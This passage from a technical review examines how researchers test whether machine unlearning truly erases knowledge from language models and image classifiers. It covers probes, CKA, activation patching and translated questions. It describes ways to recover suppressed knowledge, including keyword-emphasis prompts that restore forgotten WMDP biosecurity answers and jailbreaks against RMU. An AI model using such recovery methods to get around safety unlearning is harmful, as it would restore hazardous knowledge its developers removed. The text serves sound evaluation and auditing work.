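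Rupa and Andy's best evidence comes from a transformer with about 810,000 weights. It had memorised a continuation for each of nine short prefixes, and nine other prefixes served as controls. A second network was trained on all eighteen prefixes with a newly sampled continuation each time, so it had no fixed answer to memorise. They trained the first network to imitate the second until its recall had almost disappeared. At one later layer, a probe could still identify the memorised prefixes with 0.922 accuracy, compared with 0.589 in the second network.

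The imitator's weights had therefore kept a trace of its earlier training. This trace indicates which prefixes had a memorised continuation, but the probe does not show whether the continuation itself survived. The trace could still matter for privacy because it might reveal whether someone's data had been in the training set, though it would not be enough to recover their birth year.

### When a probe finds nothing

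A failed probe is weak evidence of erasure. Deeb and Roger point out that probes do poorly on models trained to unlearn with RMU, even though jailbreaks and retraining can recover the knowledge.

Because RMU steers activations on all forget-set text towards one fixed vector, later layers may not get the input they need to retrieve a fact they still store. A probe will then find little on these prompts, even if all the facts are still in the weights. The inequality between activations and weights allows $I(h;Y)$ to be zero when $I(\theta;Y)$ is a full bit. Probing an earlier layer helps only if the model has retrieved the fact by that layer.

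The information may also be in a form that the probe cannot use. Suppose one activation is 0 for everyone born in or after 1950, and 1 or −1 equally often for people born earlier. Both groups have the same average, so logistic regression on this activation can do no better than guess, but squaring the activation separates them perfectly. In the small autoencoder, decision trees detected a feature that a linear probe had almost completely missed. More flexible probes need the same controls, since they are also better at exploiting clues in the input.

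Knowledge can also move to a different layer, token or direction. A probe trained on the original model may fail after unlearning just because the activations have rotated, so experimenters should train a new one. Even without unlearning, the best layer to probe varies between models. In four Pythia models of different sizes, Rupa and Andy found the strongest signal at depths ranging from 38% to 92% of the way through the network.

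They also describe a probe that missed knowledge known to be present. They fine-tuned Pythia-70M until it recited a new string with near certainty, then applied a probe trained on texts the model had memorised in pretraining. The probe scored 0.500 at every layer except one, where it scored 0.521. Texts memorised in fine-tuning apparently lacked the signal this probe had learned to detect. Running the probe on the model before unlearning would have exposed the problem.

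### Training against a probe

Rupa and Andy's unlearning method, probe-geometry alignment, uses probes as part of its training. At each chosen layer, it penalises

$$\bigl(\hat w\cdot[h_{\text{memorised}}-h_{\text{control}}]\bigr)^2,$$

where $\hat w$ is the direction the probe uses, scaled to length one. The penalty pushes each memorised text and its paraphrase to the same position along that direction. Because the useful direction changes during training, the method regularly fits a new probe.

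On Pythia-70M, this lowered the typical probability of each memorised token about 26-fold, while perplexity on other text rose from 191.1 to 215.5. A new probe at the last layer then classified every held-out text wrongly, scoring 0.000. Rupa and Andy argue that the information is all still there, since reversing the probe's answers gives a score of 1.000, but an auditor might mistake the original score for complete erasure.

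However, the reversal may be an artefact of leaving out one pair at a time. Suppose the activation is a single number and there are only two pairs. In the first, the memorised text is at 1 and the control at −1. In the second, the positions are reversed. A probe trained on either pair will get the other completely wrong, even though the activation is unrelated to memorisation across both pairs. Alignment could have this effect by making the average difference over all pairs close to zero. The average over the remaining pairs would then point the opposite way from the pair left out. If that explains the score, reversing the probe should not work on memorised texts that the alignment never used.

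Other probes provide some evidence that the method left information behind. The penalty applied only to the last token's activation, so Rupa and Andy trained probes on the average activation over all tokens. At three middle layers, linear probes scored between 0.914 and 0.955. Extending the penalty to these averages lowered the score at the first of those layers to 0.548, but the best nonlinear probe there still reached 0.789. At the last layer, the score returned to 0.929. The small number of texts makes these scores uncertain, but they suggest that the training worked mainly against the kind of probe it targeted.

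The model might still recite the texts even if no probe could find the signal. Rupa and Andy tested this in the original Pythia-70M by removing one probe's direction from the activations at the fourth layer. The gap at that layer fell from 0.643 to 0.161, but the model continued to recite the texts, and their log-probability fell by at most 0.116 per token. Recitation therefore did not depend much on the probe's direction.

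In image classifiers, Gao and colleagues try to keep the final layer aligned with the features by setting each of its rows to the average features of the corresponding class. Unlearning then has to change the features, because the final layer can no longer become misaligned with them. They report that this consistently brings probe accuracy below the retrained network's, but in their own results it fails to do so for 11 of 30 combinations of method and task.

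One method, UNSIR, did score lower every time. It uses specially generated noise to damage the weights associated with a class, then restores performance on the other classes. With the modified final layer, its probe accuracy on the removed CIFAR-10 class was 31.2%, compared with 77.4% for the retrained network. The lower score does not necessarily mean better erasure, because a network that makes airplanes harder to recognise than a network never trained on them does may have learned to treat them specially.

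Jung and colleagues' method, one-point contraction, shrinks the network's outputs for forget-set pictures towards zero. Converting the features back restored only about 30% accuracy on the three removed CIFAR-10 classes, which they describe as chance level. But random guessing would give 10% among all ten classes and 33% among the three removed ones. The score is therefore consistent with features that still show that a picture belongs to one of the removed classes, but not which one. The network also has to distinguish these pictures from others at some earlier point in order to shrink only their outputs. Probing those earlier layers, with a retrained network for comparison, would show how much the unlearned network still represents about each class.

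## Activation similarity and activation patching

Training a probe takes labelled examples, and the probe may learn the answer from the labels. Experimenters can avoid labels by running the same forget-set questions through two models and comparing the activations. They can also use activation patching, which copies activations from one model's run into another's to see how the answer changes. Patching tests whether a network can still use the information in the activations, which a similarity score can't show.

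### Cosine similarity and CKA

The cosine similarity of two activations $a$ and $b$ is

$$\cos(a,b)=\frac{a\cdot b}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert}.$$

Cosine similarity is 1 if two activation vectors point in the same direction, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they point in opposite directions. The comparison makes sense only if each coordinate plays the same role in the original and unlearned models. Suppose unlearning replaced every pair of coordinates $(h_1,h_2)$ with $(-h_2,h_1)$, which is a rotation by 90 degrees. Every activation would then have a cosine similarity of 0 with its original, but the model would have lost no information, since the next layer's weights could undo the rotation exactly.

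Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed centered kernel alignment, or CKA, which ignores rotations. For each model, it takes the dot product between the activations for every pair of inputs, then compares the two resulting tables. If $X$ and $Y$ hold the two models' activations, with one row per input and each column's average subtracted, linear CKA is

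$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\lVert Y^{\mathsf T}X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^{\mathsf T}X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^{\mathsf T}Y\rVert_F},$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The score runs from 0 to 1. Rotating all the activations, or multiplying them all by the same number, leaves it unchanged.

Kornblith and colleagues wanted to find which layers correspond in networks trained from different random starting weights. CKA does this well, but looking for one missing fact is a different task. They show that CKA weights each direction by its share of the activations' variance, so a direction that varies little hardly affects the score.

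Suppose a layer's activations vary in two independent directions. One reflects the subject of the question and has a variance of 100. The other distinguishes historical fiction from romance and has a variance of 1. Deleting the second direction would remove all information about genre from the layer, but its CKA with the original would still be 0.99995. Stretching that direction a hundredfold instead would lower CKA to 0.02 but remove no information, because the next layer could divide by a hundred. A CKA score alone therefore doesn't prove that a fact survived or that it is gone.

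The stretching would not affect a measure that ignored every reversible linear change. But Kornblith and colleagues prove that such a measure can't distinguish any two representations if the activations have at least as many dimensions as there are inputs. TOFU's largest forget set has 400 questions, and Llama-2-7B's activations have 4,096 dimensions.

The choice of inputs also matters, because a CKA score from a finite sample normally establishes similarity only for the representations in that sample (*Contravariance Theory*, 2026). A score of 1 on encyclopedia articles would be little evidence about a model's activations when someone asks about Carmen Montenegro.

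### Drift as a predictor of recovery

Xu and colleagues combined CKA with several other measures to study whether relearning can reverse unlearning. Two of them use principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which a layer's activations vary most. PCA similarity is the cosine between the top direction in the original model and the top direction in the unlearned one. PCA shift records where the average activation lies along the original model's top two directions. Averaging the size of the movement over all $L$ layers gives the mean PCA distance,

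$$\frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L}\lVert p_i^{\text{unlearned}}-p_i^{\text{original}}\rVert,$$

where $p_i$ is the position of layer $i$'s average activation in that plane. They also estimated Fisher information, a measure of each weight's sensitivity based on squared gradients.

After a single unlearning request with gradient ascent, CKA and PCA similarity stayed close to 1 in nearly every layer of Yi-6B, and Fisher information changed only slightly. Xu and colleagues interpret this as superficial forgetting. After 100 requests, the results depended heavily on the learning rate. The table shows accuracy on the forget set, in percent, for some of the 100-request runs.

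| Model and method | Learning rate | Mean PCA distance after unlearning | Accuracy after unlearning | Accuracy after relearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-6B, gradient ascent | 0.000005 | 11.5 | 9.1 | 80.0 |
| Yi-6B, gradient ascent | 0.00003 | 133.2 | 0.0 | 2.1 |
| Qwen3-14B, gradient ascent | 0.000005 | 40.4 | 48.4 | 77.0 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, gradient ascent | 0.000005 | 2.6 | 0.0 | 77.2 |
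| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, gradient ascent | 0.00006 | 33.9 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, NPO | 0.00006 | 1.3 | 20.6 | 43.6 |

Both Yi-6B runs ruined accuracy on the forget set, but only the model that had moved a short distance recovered, so the distance gave information that accuracy alone did not. Xu and colleagues conclude that a large distance predicts failure to recover, provided the amount and source of the relearning data stay fixed.

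The rule doesn't carry over from one model to another. A distance of 40.4 went with good recovery in Qwen3-14B, while 33.9 went with almost none in Llama-3-8B-Instruct. One reason may be that the distance is in the units of the activations, so it tends to be greater in models with larger activations. But this can't explain the difference between methods within Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Relearning restored 77.2% accuracy after gradient ascent had moved the activations by 2.6, but only 43.6% after NPO had moved them by 1.3.

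Failure to recover also doesn't imply targeted erasure. In the Yi-6B run that didn't recover, which falls in the irreversible, catastrophic regime, the distance was 133.2 on forget-set inputs and 121.5 on retain-set inputs, so the whole model had drifted. The change was more selective in the case Xu and colleagues call seemingly irreversible but non-catastrophic, where the distances were 26.0 and 8.4. Even that difference doesn't establish erasure, because a learned inhibition that acts mainly on forget-set inputs would also move their activations further.

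Xu and colleagues explain drift by treating unlearning as a small change to each layer's weights. The effect on the output is a sum of terms, some from single layers and others from combinations of layers. When the changes are small, the single-layer terms dominate, but larger changes interact across layers and accumulate. This explains why small changes keep similarity high, but the argument is about the size of the changes, not which information they affect.

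Another weakness of Fisher information is that it depends partly on the output. With two possible answers, the gradient that reaches earlier layers is proportional to $1-p(y)$. Changing one output bias so that the probability of the right answer falls from 0.9 to 0.1 therefore makes the squared gradient on that question 81 times as large for every earlier weight, even though none of those weights has changed.

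All these comparisons are with the original model, so they don't show how similar an unlearned model would be to it if the facts had been erased. A retrained model also resembles the original, because the two share a language, a question format and most of their training data. If its CKA with the original on the forgotten questions were 0.98, the same score for an unlearned model would be expected after erasure and would not be evidence that the facts had survived. High similarity would begin to suggest retention only if it exceeded the retrained model's by more than chance variation between training runs.

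### Two directions of patching

An experimenter can patch activations between the original and unlearned models in either direction. Writing means copying the original model's activations into the unlearned model. Reading means copying the unlearned model's activations into the original model, whose later layers still work.

One problem with copying activations from the original model into the unlearned one is that the original may supply the answer. By the later layers, its activations for a question about Montenegro's genre already encode "historical fiction". After the last layer, only normalisation and the matrix that produces the logits remain. If these steps are intact, copying the activations at that point makes the unlearned model give the original's answer, whatever the rest of its weights contain. The same would happen with a model that had never been trained on anything about Montenegro,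 and the patching experiment in *TULIP* did make models output facts they had never learned.

If patching activations from a model that can recall the fact into the unlearned model restores the answer, the layers after the patch still function. This is evidence that the unlearned model stores the fact only if the same patch fails in a retrained model. Patching from the unlearned model into a model that can recall the fact gives the unlearned model no help, but the receiving model might produce the answer without using the patched activations. This test also needs a retrained model as a control.

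### Restoring coefficients and value vectors

*Dissecting Fine-Tuning Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2024) used activation patching to find which parts of a network produce the effect of unlearning. The researchers chose ten well-known concepts for LLaMA2-7B, such as Harry Potter, and ten for OLMo-7B, such as diabetes. For each concept, they took 6,000 passages of pretraining-style text and unlearned them with gradient difference or with DPO, the preference-training method from which NPO derives.

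The researchers restored one component of the unlearned model at a time, over five neighbouring layers. They put back the original value vectors of the MLP layers, or the coefficients by which the original model multiplied them for the same question, or the outputs of its attention layers. Their score is

$$1-\frac{E_{\text{restored}}}{E_{\text{unlearned}}},$$

where $E$ is the average squared difference from the original model's logits over the next 30 tokens. A score of 0 means no improvement, and 1 means that the logits have returned to their original values.

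Restoring value vectors gave scores below 0.001 in every layer, while restoring the coefficients in just the last two or three layers gave 0.8 or more. Restoring attention outputs in the middle and later layers gave more than 0.3, but most of this came from their effect on later coefficients. When the researchers held the other components at their unlearned values, restoring attention gave only about 0.08 in LLaMA2-7B and 0.2 in OLMo-7B, while restoring the last layers' coefficients still gave 0.8. They conclude that unlearning changes how a model retrieves knowledge but does not change the knowledge stored in the value vectors.

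The score of 0.001 is weaker evidence for this than it seems. If unlearning has driven a coefficient to zero, restoring the value vector it multiplies has no effect, whether or not that vector was damaged. The score of 0.8 is better evidence, because restoring a coefficient brings back the original contribution only if the unlearned model's value vector still works. The value vectors in the last layers must therefore have largely survived.

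However, those vectors may not contain the facts. A value vector near the output might only make "Hogwarts" more likely, and the coefficients determine which of thousands of these vectors the layer adds. The restored coefficients came from the original model's run on the question, so they may have carried the answer. A model never trained on text about Harry Potter might produce the same names if given the same coefficients. The experiment did not include such a model as a control. Creating one would have required repeating pretraining without the relevant text.

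Part of the 0.8 score may reflect repair of general damage to the model's ordinary behaviour. In a separate test with four unlearning methods, the researchers compared the wording of answers before and after unlearning and found that answers to unrelated questions changed along with answers about the target. Measuring the same score on unrelated questions would show how much of the 0.8 comes from this general repair.

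They left the output matrix and the normalisation layers out of the analysis because the cosine similarity between the old and new weights was above 0.999. They acknowledge that such small changes might still matter. The example of a single output bias shows that a change can be tiny compared with the rest of a matrix and still alter an answer.

### Image features that retraining did not remove

*Suppression or Deletion* does include a retrained control. The researchers took an image transformer pretrained on ImageNet-21K, a large collection of labelled photographs, and fine-tuned it on CIFAR-10 or on ImageNette, which has ten classes from ImageNet. They then applied twelve methods. One of these, the control, was to retrain the pretrained checkpoint on nine of the ten classes, leaving out the class to be forgotten (birds in CIFAR-10, petrol pumps in ImageNette).

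To select what to write, they used a sparse autoencoder, a network that expresses each activation as a combination of a few features from a large set. They kept 20 features for CIFAR-10 and 40 for ImageNette that were active on most pictures of the forgotten class and on few others. Deleting these features from the original model's activations lowered its accuracy on the class by 83 to 99 points, depending on the layer and dataset, and changed its accuracy on the other classes by at most about half a point.

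The researchers then changed each selected feature in the unlearned model to

$$\hat h = h_{\text{unl}}+10\,(h_{\text{orig}}-h_{\text{unl}}).$$

Multiplying the difference by 10 overshoots the original value, which a multiplier of 1 would have restored. If a feature had strength 1 in the original model and 0.8 in the unlearned one, the formula raises it to 2.8. If it had fallen to 0, the formula raises it to 10.

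The table shows percent accuracy on the forgotten class after steering at each of three layers. All six models scored 0% before steering.

| Method | CIFAR-10, layers 8, 9 and 10 | ImageNette, layers 8, 9 and 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining from the pretrained checkpoint | 95.7, 99.6, 99.4 | 43.4, 84.8, 99.0 |
| Random labels | 100, 100, 100 | 4.3, 82.8, 99.8 |
| SalUn, which changes the weights most relevant to the forget set | 63.3, 72.8, 96.3 | 33.2, 97.1, 100 |
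| L1-Sparse, which pushes many weights towards zero | 97.6, 99.1, 99.4 | 84.7, 91.2, 96.9 |
| UNSIR | 38.5, 86.7, 86.7 | 20.8, 51.6, 82.3 |
| EU-K, which resets layers | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

The researchers conclude that most of the methods only suppress the class. They say the same of retraining, and their explanation is that the checkpoint learned robust features in pretraining. This is plausible, since the checkpoint probably had features for birds. But it also means high restoration can't show whether an unlearning method removed what fine-tuning had added. On CIFAR-10, a network trained with random labels exceeds the retrained one by at most 4.3 points. Recovery is about as likely whether or not the network learned the class in fine-tuning, so observing it barely changes the odds of suppression versus erasure.

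Most of the evidence for suppression disappears in comparison with the retrained network. On ImageNette, several methods score well below the retrained network at layer 8. L1-Sparse is the clear exception, scoring 41 points above it at that layer. SalUn scores 12 points above it at layer 9. These differences are worth following up, but they are much narrower than a general finding of suppression.

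Pretrained features also don't fully explain why the retrained network answered "bird". Retraining included no pictures with that label, so the network had no chance to learn which output went with the features. Perhaps training on the other nine classes taught it to lower the "bird" output whenever their features were present, so exaggerated features of another kind raised that output by default. Repeating the experiment with a multiplier of 1, or with randomly chosen features, would help show how much of the restoration came from the strength of the steering.

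EU-K's score of 0% has the opposite problem. The researchers interpret it as effective deletion, but the formula adds ten times the difference between the two models, so it adds nothing where they agree. If EU-K resets only layers after the steered one, the bird features at the steered layer are unchanged, and the steered model is identical to the unlearned model. It would score 0% because nothing had been deleted at that layer.

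Even if EU-K did change the features at the steered layer, a failed readout could explain the result. Layers that start again from random weights may learn to rely on different features, so strengthening the old ones would not produce the right label. Training a new probe on the steered layer, in both EU-K's network and the retrained one, would distinguish deletion from both of these explanations.

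In some networks, steering lowered accuracy. The unlearning method Bad-T left 9.5% accuracy on birds, and steering to restore the bird features reduced it to 0.6% or less at all three layers. Low accuracy after steering is therefore poor evidence that the features are gone.

### Reading with the original model

Lee and colleagues read activations in the other direction to calculate their Unlearning Depth Score. They mostly used a Llama model with about a billion weights and the TOFU forget set of 20 authors. For each question, they separated the fact in the answer from the words leading up to it, such as "historical fiction" in "predominantly writes in the genre of historical fiction".

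They feed each model the question and the correct answer together, and look at the probability it gives to each token of the fact given everything before it. The models therefore never have to generate the answer themselves. The score takes four steps:

1. Run the original model and record the log-probability of the fact.
2. At one layer, replace its activations with the retrained model's at the positions that predict the fact, and measure how far the log-probability drops. Repeat this for every layer.
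3. Keep the layers where the drop exceeds 0.05. At these layers, the original model holds information about the fact that the retrained model lacks.
4. Repeat the patching with the unlearned model's activations, and compare the new drops with the old ones.

With $d_l$ for the drop from the retrained model's activations at layer $l$ and $u_l$ for the drop from the unlearned model's, the score is

$$\frac{\sum_l d_l\,r_l}{\sum_l d_l},\qquad r_l=\frac{u_l}{d_l}\ \text{ limited to between 0 and 1.}$$

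Suppose two layers qualify. The retrained model's activations cause drops of 0.5 and 1.5, and the unlearned model's cause drops of 0.1 and 1.2. The ratios are 0.2 and 0.8. Because the second layer held more of the information, it counts three times as much, and the score is

$$\frac{0.5\times0.2+1.5\times0.8}{0.5+1.5}=0.65.$$

On this scale, 0 means the knowledge is intact and 1 means it has fallen to the retrained model's level, so about two-thirds of the difference is gone. The scale does not measure information in bits.

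The original model may produce the answer by itself, and the retrained model's drops also help account for this. The patch replaces activations only where the model predicts the fact, so later layers can still look up the fact from the original activations for the author's name. In one example, patching in the retrained model's activations caused a drop of only 0.053 at layer 7, but 0.838 at layer 11 and 1.713 at layer 15. Earlier patches left more layers to repair the change. Dividing by these drops corrects for the repair, but it also gives early layers little weight in the score.

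Lee and colleagues checked the scale with models trained on part of the forget set. For the model with a billion weights, the original scored 0.002, a model trained without a tenth of the forget set scored 0.153, and one trained without half of it scored 0.496. The retrained model scores 1 by definition. For Llama with eight billion weights, the models trained without a tenth and without half of the forget set scored 0.101 and 0.455.

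### Twenty measures compared

Lee and colleagues compared their score with 19 other measures on faithfulness and robustness. For faithfulness, they repeated Dorna and colleagues' test of how well a measure separates 30 models trained on the facts from 30 that were not. For robustness, they took 150 models unlearned with eight methods, lowered the precision of the weights to four bits or fine-tuned the models for one pass on the forget set, and checked how stable each measure was. The relearning column below is near 1 if a measure changes as much for an unlearned model as for the retrained one.

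| Measure | Faithfulness | Stability under relearning |
|---|---|---|
| Unlearning Depth Score | 0.971 | 0.900 |
| Truth ratio, based on TOFU's comparison of right and wrong answers | 0.947 | 0.234 |
| Logit lens | 0.927 | 0.812 |
| Fisher information | 0.712 | 0.946 |
| CKA | 0.648 | 0.013 |

The logit lens applies the original model's output matrix directly to an intermediate activation, skipping the layers in between. It needs no patching, but a rotation of the activation can easily distort its result. Lee and colleagues give the example of a model trained by preference optimisation to reply "I don't know". On a question whose answer was "historical fiction", the logit lens gave an erasure score of 0.801, while the depth score was 0.209. At layers 7 to 13, the output matrix could not decode the answer at all, but the original model's remaining layers largely could. The two methods agree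 at the last layer because only the output stage follows it.

CKA's poor result fits the argument that it is insensitive to single facts. It doesn't directly refute Xu and colleagues, though, who measured similarity to the original model and asked whether drift predicts recovery. Lee and colleagues measured how far an unlearned model had moved towards the retrained one:

$$\frac{\mathrm{CKA}(\text{unlearned},\text{retrained})-\mathrm{CKA}(\text{original},\text{retrained})}{1-\mathrm{CKA}(\text{original},\text{retrained})}.$$

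They asked whether this number could be used to identify which models had learned the facts. A measure that fails at this can still be useful for detecting when a model is too damaged to recover.

None of the 60 models in the faithfulness test had undergone unlearning, the same limitation as in Dorna and colleagues' work. If Deeb and Roger's model with deliberately suppressed birthdays received a low depth score, that would show that the measure can also detect hidden facts.

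Stability is also desirable only if the original score was right. Lee and colleagues argue that output measures jump after relearning because residual knowledge allows rapid recovery, and that a good measure should have detected this knowledge beforehand. This is reasonable, but a measure that hardly responds to anything would also be stable, so the robustness figures mean little without the faithfulness figures.

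### Differences between methods and questions

A depth score of 0.77 best separated the 30 models with the facts from the 30 without. Lee and colleagues chose the best settings for each of the eight unlearning methods using measures of forgetting, privacy and usefulness, but not the depth score. Only two of the eight chosen models scored above 0.77. The RMU model scored 0.667, the NPO model 0.619, the gradient difference model 0.515, and the model trained to say "I don't know" 0.251.

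The settings mattered as much as the method. When the researchers also used the depth score to choose a model, they selected an NPO model with a higher learning rate. This raised NPO's score by 0.199, from 0.619 to about 0.82, which is on the other side of the line. Saying that NPO erases or suppresses knowledge would therefore be misleading without the settings.

The score also varied with the type of answer. In one model trained to say "I don't know", the average was 0.624 for yes-or-no answers and between 0.025 and 0.049 for names, book titles and other facts. Lee and colleagues suggest that "I don't know" acts as a negation of a yes-or-no answer and so changes deeper layers, but is unrelated in meaning to a person's name.

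A simpler explanation may be where each word appears in the answer. "Yes" comes at the start, where this model has learned to begin its refusal. A name typically comes after words such as "The author's full name is", which the test supplies. The model is then past the point where it would have refused, so it may use its ordinary knowledge. Placing "yes" later in the sentence would help distinguish between the two explanations. Under either explanation, the low scores for other facts are good evidence of suppression, since the original model could recover almost all the information it needed from the unlearned model's activations.

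### When the original cannot read the fact

A high depth score is harder to interpret than a low one. The original model's later layers were trained on activations in the original's own coordinates. If unlearning rotated the activations and adjusted the following layers to match, the unlearned model might retain all the knowledge, but the original's later layers might be unable to use it. The "historical fiction" example shows only that later layers can handle some distortion. Fitting a linear conversion between the two models' activations before patching, as Jung and colleagues did for image classifiers, could correct for a rotation. The experimenter would have to fit it on retained questions so that it could not supply the forgotten answers.

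A collapsed model also gets a high score. Its noisy activations make every answer less likely, and because the ratio is capped at 1, it gets the same score as a model that matches the retrained model perfectly. Lee and colleagues recommend checking general usefulness alongside the score. Patching the same model's activations for retained facts would be a more direct check.

Even a depth score of 1 measures only activations, not weights. As with a failed probe, the model may still store a fact that it no longer retrieves, for instance after RMU. A high score is therefore a reason to try relearning on independent facts, but it can't replace that test.

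The score needs a retrained model, which rarely exists for knowledge from pretraining. Without one, an experimenter can still patch the unlearned model's activations into the original and average the drops over all layers and questions. This average ranked the 150 models almost exactly as the full score did, with a rank correlation of 0.994, so it is enough for choosing between methods or settings. But an average drop of 0.4, for example, could mean that unlearning completely erased a fact stored weakly in the original model or partly erased one stored strongly. Only a comparison with the retrained model's drop would distinguish the two.

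## Behaviour on changed inputs and compressed weights

Activation patching requires access to the internals of two networks. A simpler experiment is to leave the unlearned model unchanged and test it on the same fact in another way, such as with new wording, in another language or through an unfamiliar task.

### Predictions for a new wording

In the two-option model of Carmen Montenegro's genre, the gap between the right and wrong logits was $k\,s(x) - m\,g(x)$, where $s$ is the stored signal, $k$ is how strongly it is passed on, $g$ is the detector that triggers inhibition, and $m$ is the strength of that inhibition. Suppose $k = m = 2.197$. On the wording used in unlearning, $s$ and $g$ are both 1, so the gap is 0 and the model guesses. If a Turkish translation leaves $s$ at 1 but $g$ is only 0.2, the gap is 1.758 and the right answer has a probability of 0.85. Inhibition learned on some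 inputs should therefore fail on inputs unlike them.

A cut near the output should stop the model from answering any English version of the question, but the model might still answer in Turkish, which uses other output tokens. Complete erasure should leave the model guessing on every version of the question.

A path that is only weakened can also leak. Suppose $k$ has fallen to 0.8, there is no inhibitor, and a general preference for "romance" subtracts 1 from the gap. The usual question gives a gap of −0.2, so the model answers wrongly. If rewording the question raises the signal from 1 to 1.5, the gap becomes 0.2 and the model answers correctly again. A leak is therefore evidence against complete erasure, but it does not show that there is an inhibitor.

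### A fact stored in two places

Redundant storage can produce the same pattern. The original model may have stored Montenegro's genre twice, in weights that respond to her name and in others that respond to the titles of her books. If unlearning destroys only the first copy, the model fails when asked directly for her genre but still answers correctly when asked about one of her novels. The weights still determine her genre, so the fact as a whole is not erased, but nothing inhibits it either.

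The two explanations predict different results for the direct question, which the model fails to answer. If a shared inhibitor blocks the answer, the model should still retrieve the genre in the layers before the inhibitor acts, and patching those activations into the original model should preserve the answer. Switching off the inhibitor should also bring the answer back. If one copy was destroyed, the model should retrieve nothing at any layer when asked the direct question, and there would be no inhibitor to switch off.

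An inhibitor can also disrupt answers on other subjects, which the loss of one copy of the knowledge would not explain. In one case, a question that a model had been trained to forget made it worse at locating the Eiffel Tower.

Experimenters could also control the number of copies by teaching some invented facts in one format and others in several, then unlearning all of them in one format. Leaks due to redundancy should occur mostly among the facts taught in several formats. Leaks due to inhibition should depend more on how much the new question differs from the unlearning text. This would not separate the two causes perfectly, because a network may store a fact redundantly even if it learned the fact from a single sentence.

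### Emphasising words in the question

Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models*, recovered unlearned answers by adding a short instruction to the question. They used Llama-2-7B, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-14B. The unlearning targets were BBC news articles, the Harry Potter books and WMDP's biosecurity questions. The six unlearning methods were RMU, task vectors, and the four combinations of gradient ascent or NPO with one of two retain-set terms.

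They first measured how much each token in a question contributes to an answer:

$$C(x_i, y) = \mathrm{LP}(x, y) - \mathrm{LP}(x \setminus x_i,\, y).$$

Here $\mathrm{LP}$ is the average log-probability of the answer's tokens, and $x \setminus x_i$ is the question without token $x_i$. The keywords are the tokens with the largest positive contributions. One question asked what pay rise nurses in Scotland had accepted. The original model answered 6.5%, relying on words such as "rise" and "Scotland", while the unlearned model answered 7% and relied on other words.

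On the news questions, the keywords before and after unlearning largely matched in 69.6% of cases where the model still answered correctly, and in 35.4% of cases where it did not. Zhang and colleagues conclude that unlearning works by disrupting the model's focus on keywords. But the comparison is partly circular, because they calculated the later keywords for whatever answer the unlearned model gave, and a different answer tends to depend on different words in any model.

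The recovery experiment is more informative. To each question the original model had answered correctly, the researchers added an instruction containing keywords from the question, such as "Your answer should focus on How, Northern." They tried different subsets of the keywords and always took the model's most likely output. The table compares the percentage of forgotten answers that returned, averaged over the six methods, with the result of sampling several answers to the unchanged question.

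| Target | Emphasising keywords | Sampling several answers |
|---|---|---|
| News | 51.2 | 33.8 |
| Harry Potter books | 30.7 | 15.3 |
| WMDP biosecurity | 54.4 | 31.3 |

The added words come from the question, so they do not state the answer. But trying many subsets gives the model many chances to be right. If each attempt on a four-choice question were an independent guess, three attempts would include the right answer 58% of the time, more than the recovery rate on WMDP. Real attempts are not independent, so guessing would succeed less often than this, but the WMDP recovery rate is still weak evidence without a control.

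The news and book questions have open answers, which are much harder to hit by chance, but picking the subset of keywords that works still requires knowing the right answer. Five keywords have 31 non-empty subsets, so the choice can supply up to about 5 bits of information about the answer. That may be enough to pick the right one from a few plausible pay rises, but not to produce an unfamiliar name. Running the same search on a model that never learned the news articles would show how many answers the search finds by luck.

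Results also differ widely between methods, which the averages don't show. On news, emphasis brought back 83.3% of the answers after unlearning with a task vector and 9.5% after RMU. Repeating words from the question may do little to stop RMU from steering activations, so the low figure isn't a sign that RMU erased more.

Where answers did return, complete erasure is unlikely, but either form of suppression could be the cause. The added instruction might make the question less similar to the forget set, so that a detector misses it, or it might strengthen a signal passing through a weakened path.

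### One fact in five languages

Translation changes a question much more than emphasis does. Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs*, translated TOFU from English into Chinese, German, Russian and Turkish. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on TOFU's 200 invented authors in one language, trained it to forget two of them in the same or another language, then asked it about those two. Their main unlearning method trains the model to prefer replying "I don't know" over giving the true answer. A separate language model judged whether each reply meant the same as the reference answer.

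The table shows the change in score, in percentage points, when the questions are in the language the model learned the facts in. Each figure is an average over five choices of forgotten authors.

| Language of the facts | Score before | Unlearned in English | in Chinese | in German | in Russian | in Turkish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 93 | −90 | −7 | −17 | −13 | −16 |
| Chinese | 82 | 0 | −77 | +2 | +2 | +6 |
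| German | 90 | −41 | −3 | −86 | −10 | −8 |
| Russian | 95 | −10 | −6 | −11 | −90 | −3 |
| Turkish | 99 | −55 | −17 | −29 | −16 | −95 |

Unlearning removed nearly all the right answers when it was done in the original language, but usually left most of them when it was done in another, so its effect depended heavily on the inputs used for unlearning. Redundant storage seems a less likely explanation for the surviving answers here than for facts learned in pretraining, because each model had learned about the authors in only one language.

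The Turkish row shows how far unlearning can spread between languages. The model taught in Turkish scored only 11% when asked in English, yet unlearning in English lowered its Turkish score by 55 points. Xiang and colleagues suggest that questions in both languages reach a shared internal representation, but that the model then has trouble producing the answer in English.

They tested this on models that had not yet unlearned anything. A model taught in English scored 11% on German questions when it answered in German. It scored 61 points higher when they told it to answer the same questions in English. It had evidently stored the facts and could reach them from a German question, but often could not express them in German. This resembles disconnection, although no one had suppressed anything. Unlearning also tended to transfer more between pairs of languages that gained more from this instruction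 (correlation 0.50).

A detector for names might also explain some of the transfer. An author's name would look much the same in English, German and Turkish, but not in Chinese or Russian if the translations changed its script. An "I don't know" response tied to the name would therefore carry over more easily between the first three languages. The Turkish row fits this explanation, but the German row fits it less well, since unlearning in Turkish barely affected facts taught in German. Keeping every name in Latin script would test the idea.

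Xiang and colleagues also compared activations at the last token of each question before and after unlearning. Cosine similarity stayed high through the early and middle layers and fell mainly in the late ones. They interpret this as suppression at the stage where the model produces its answer. As with any similarity score, a high value in the early layers is weak evidence that the facts survived, and they acknowledge that cosine similarity does not measure retrieval directly.

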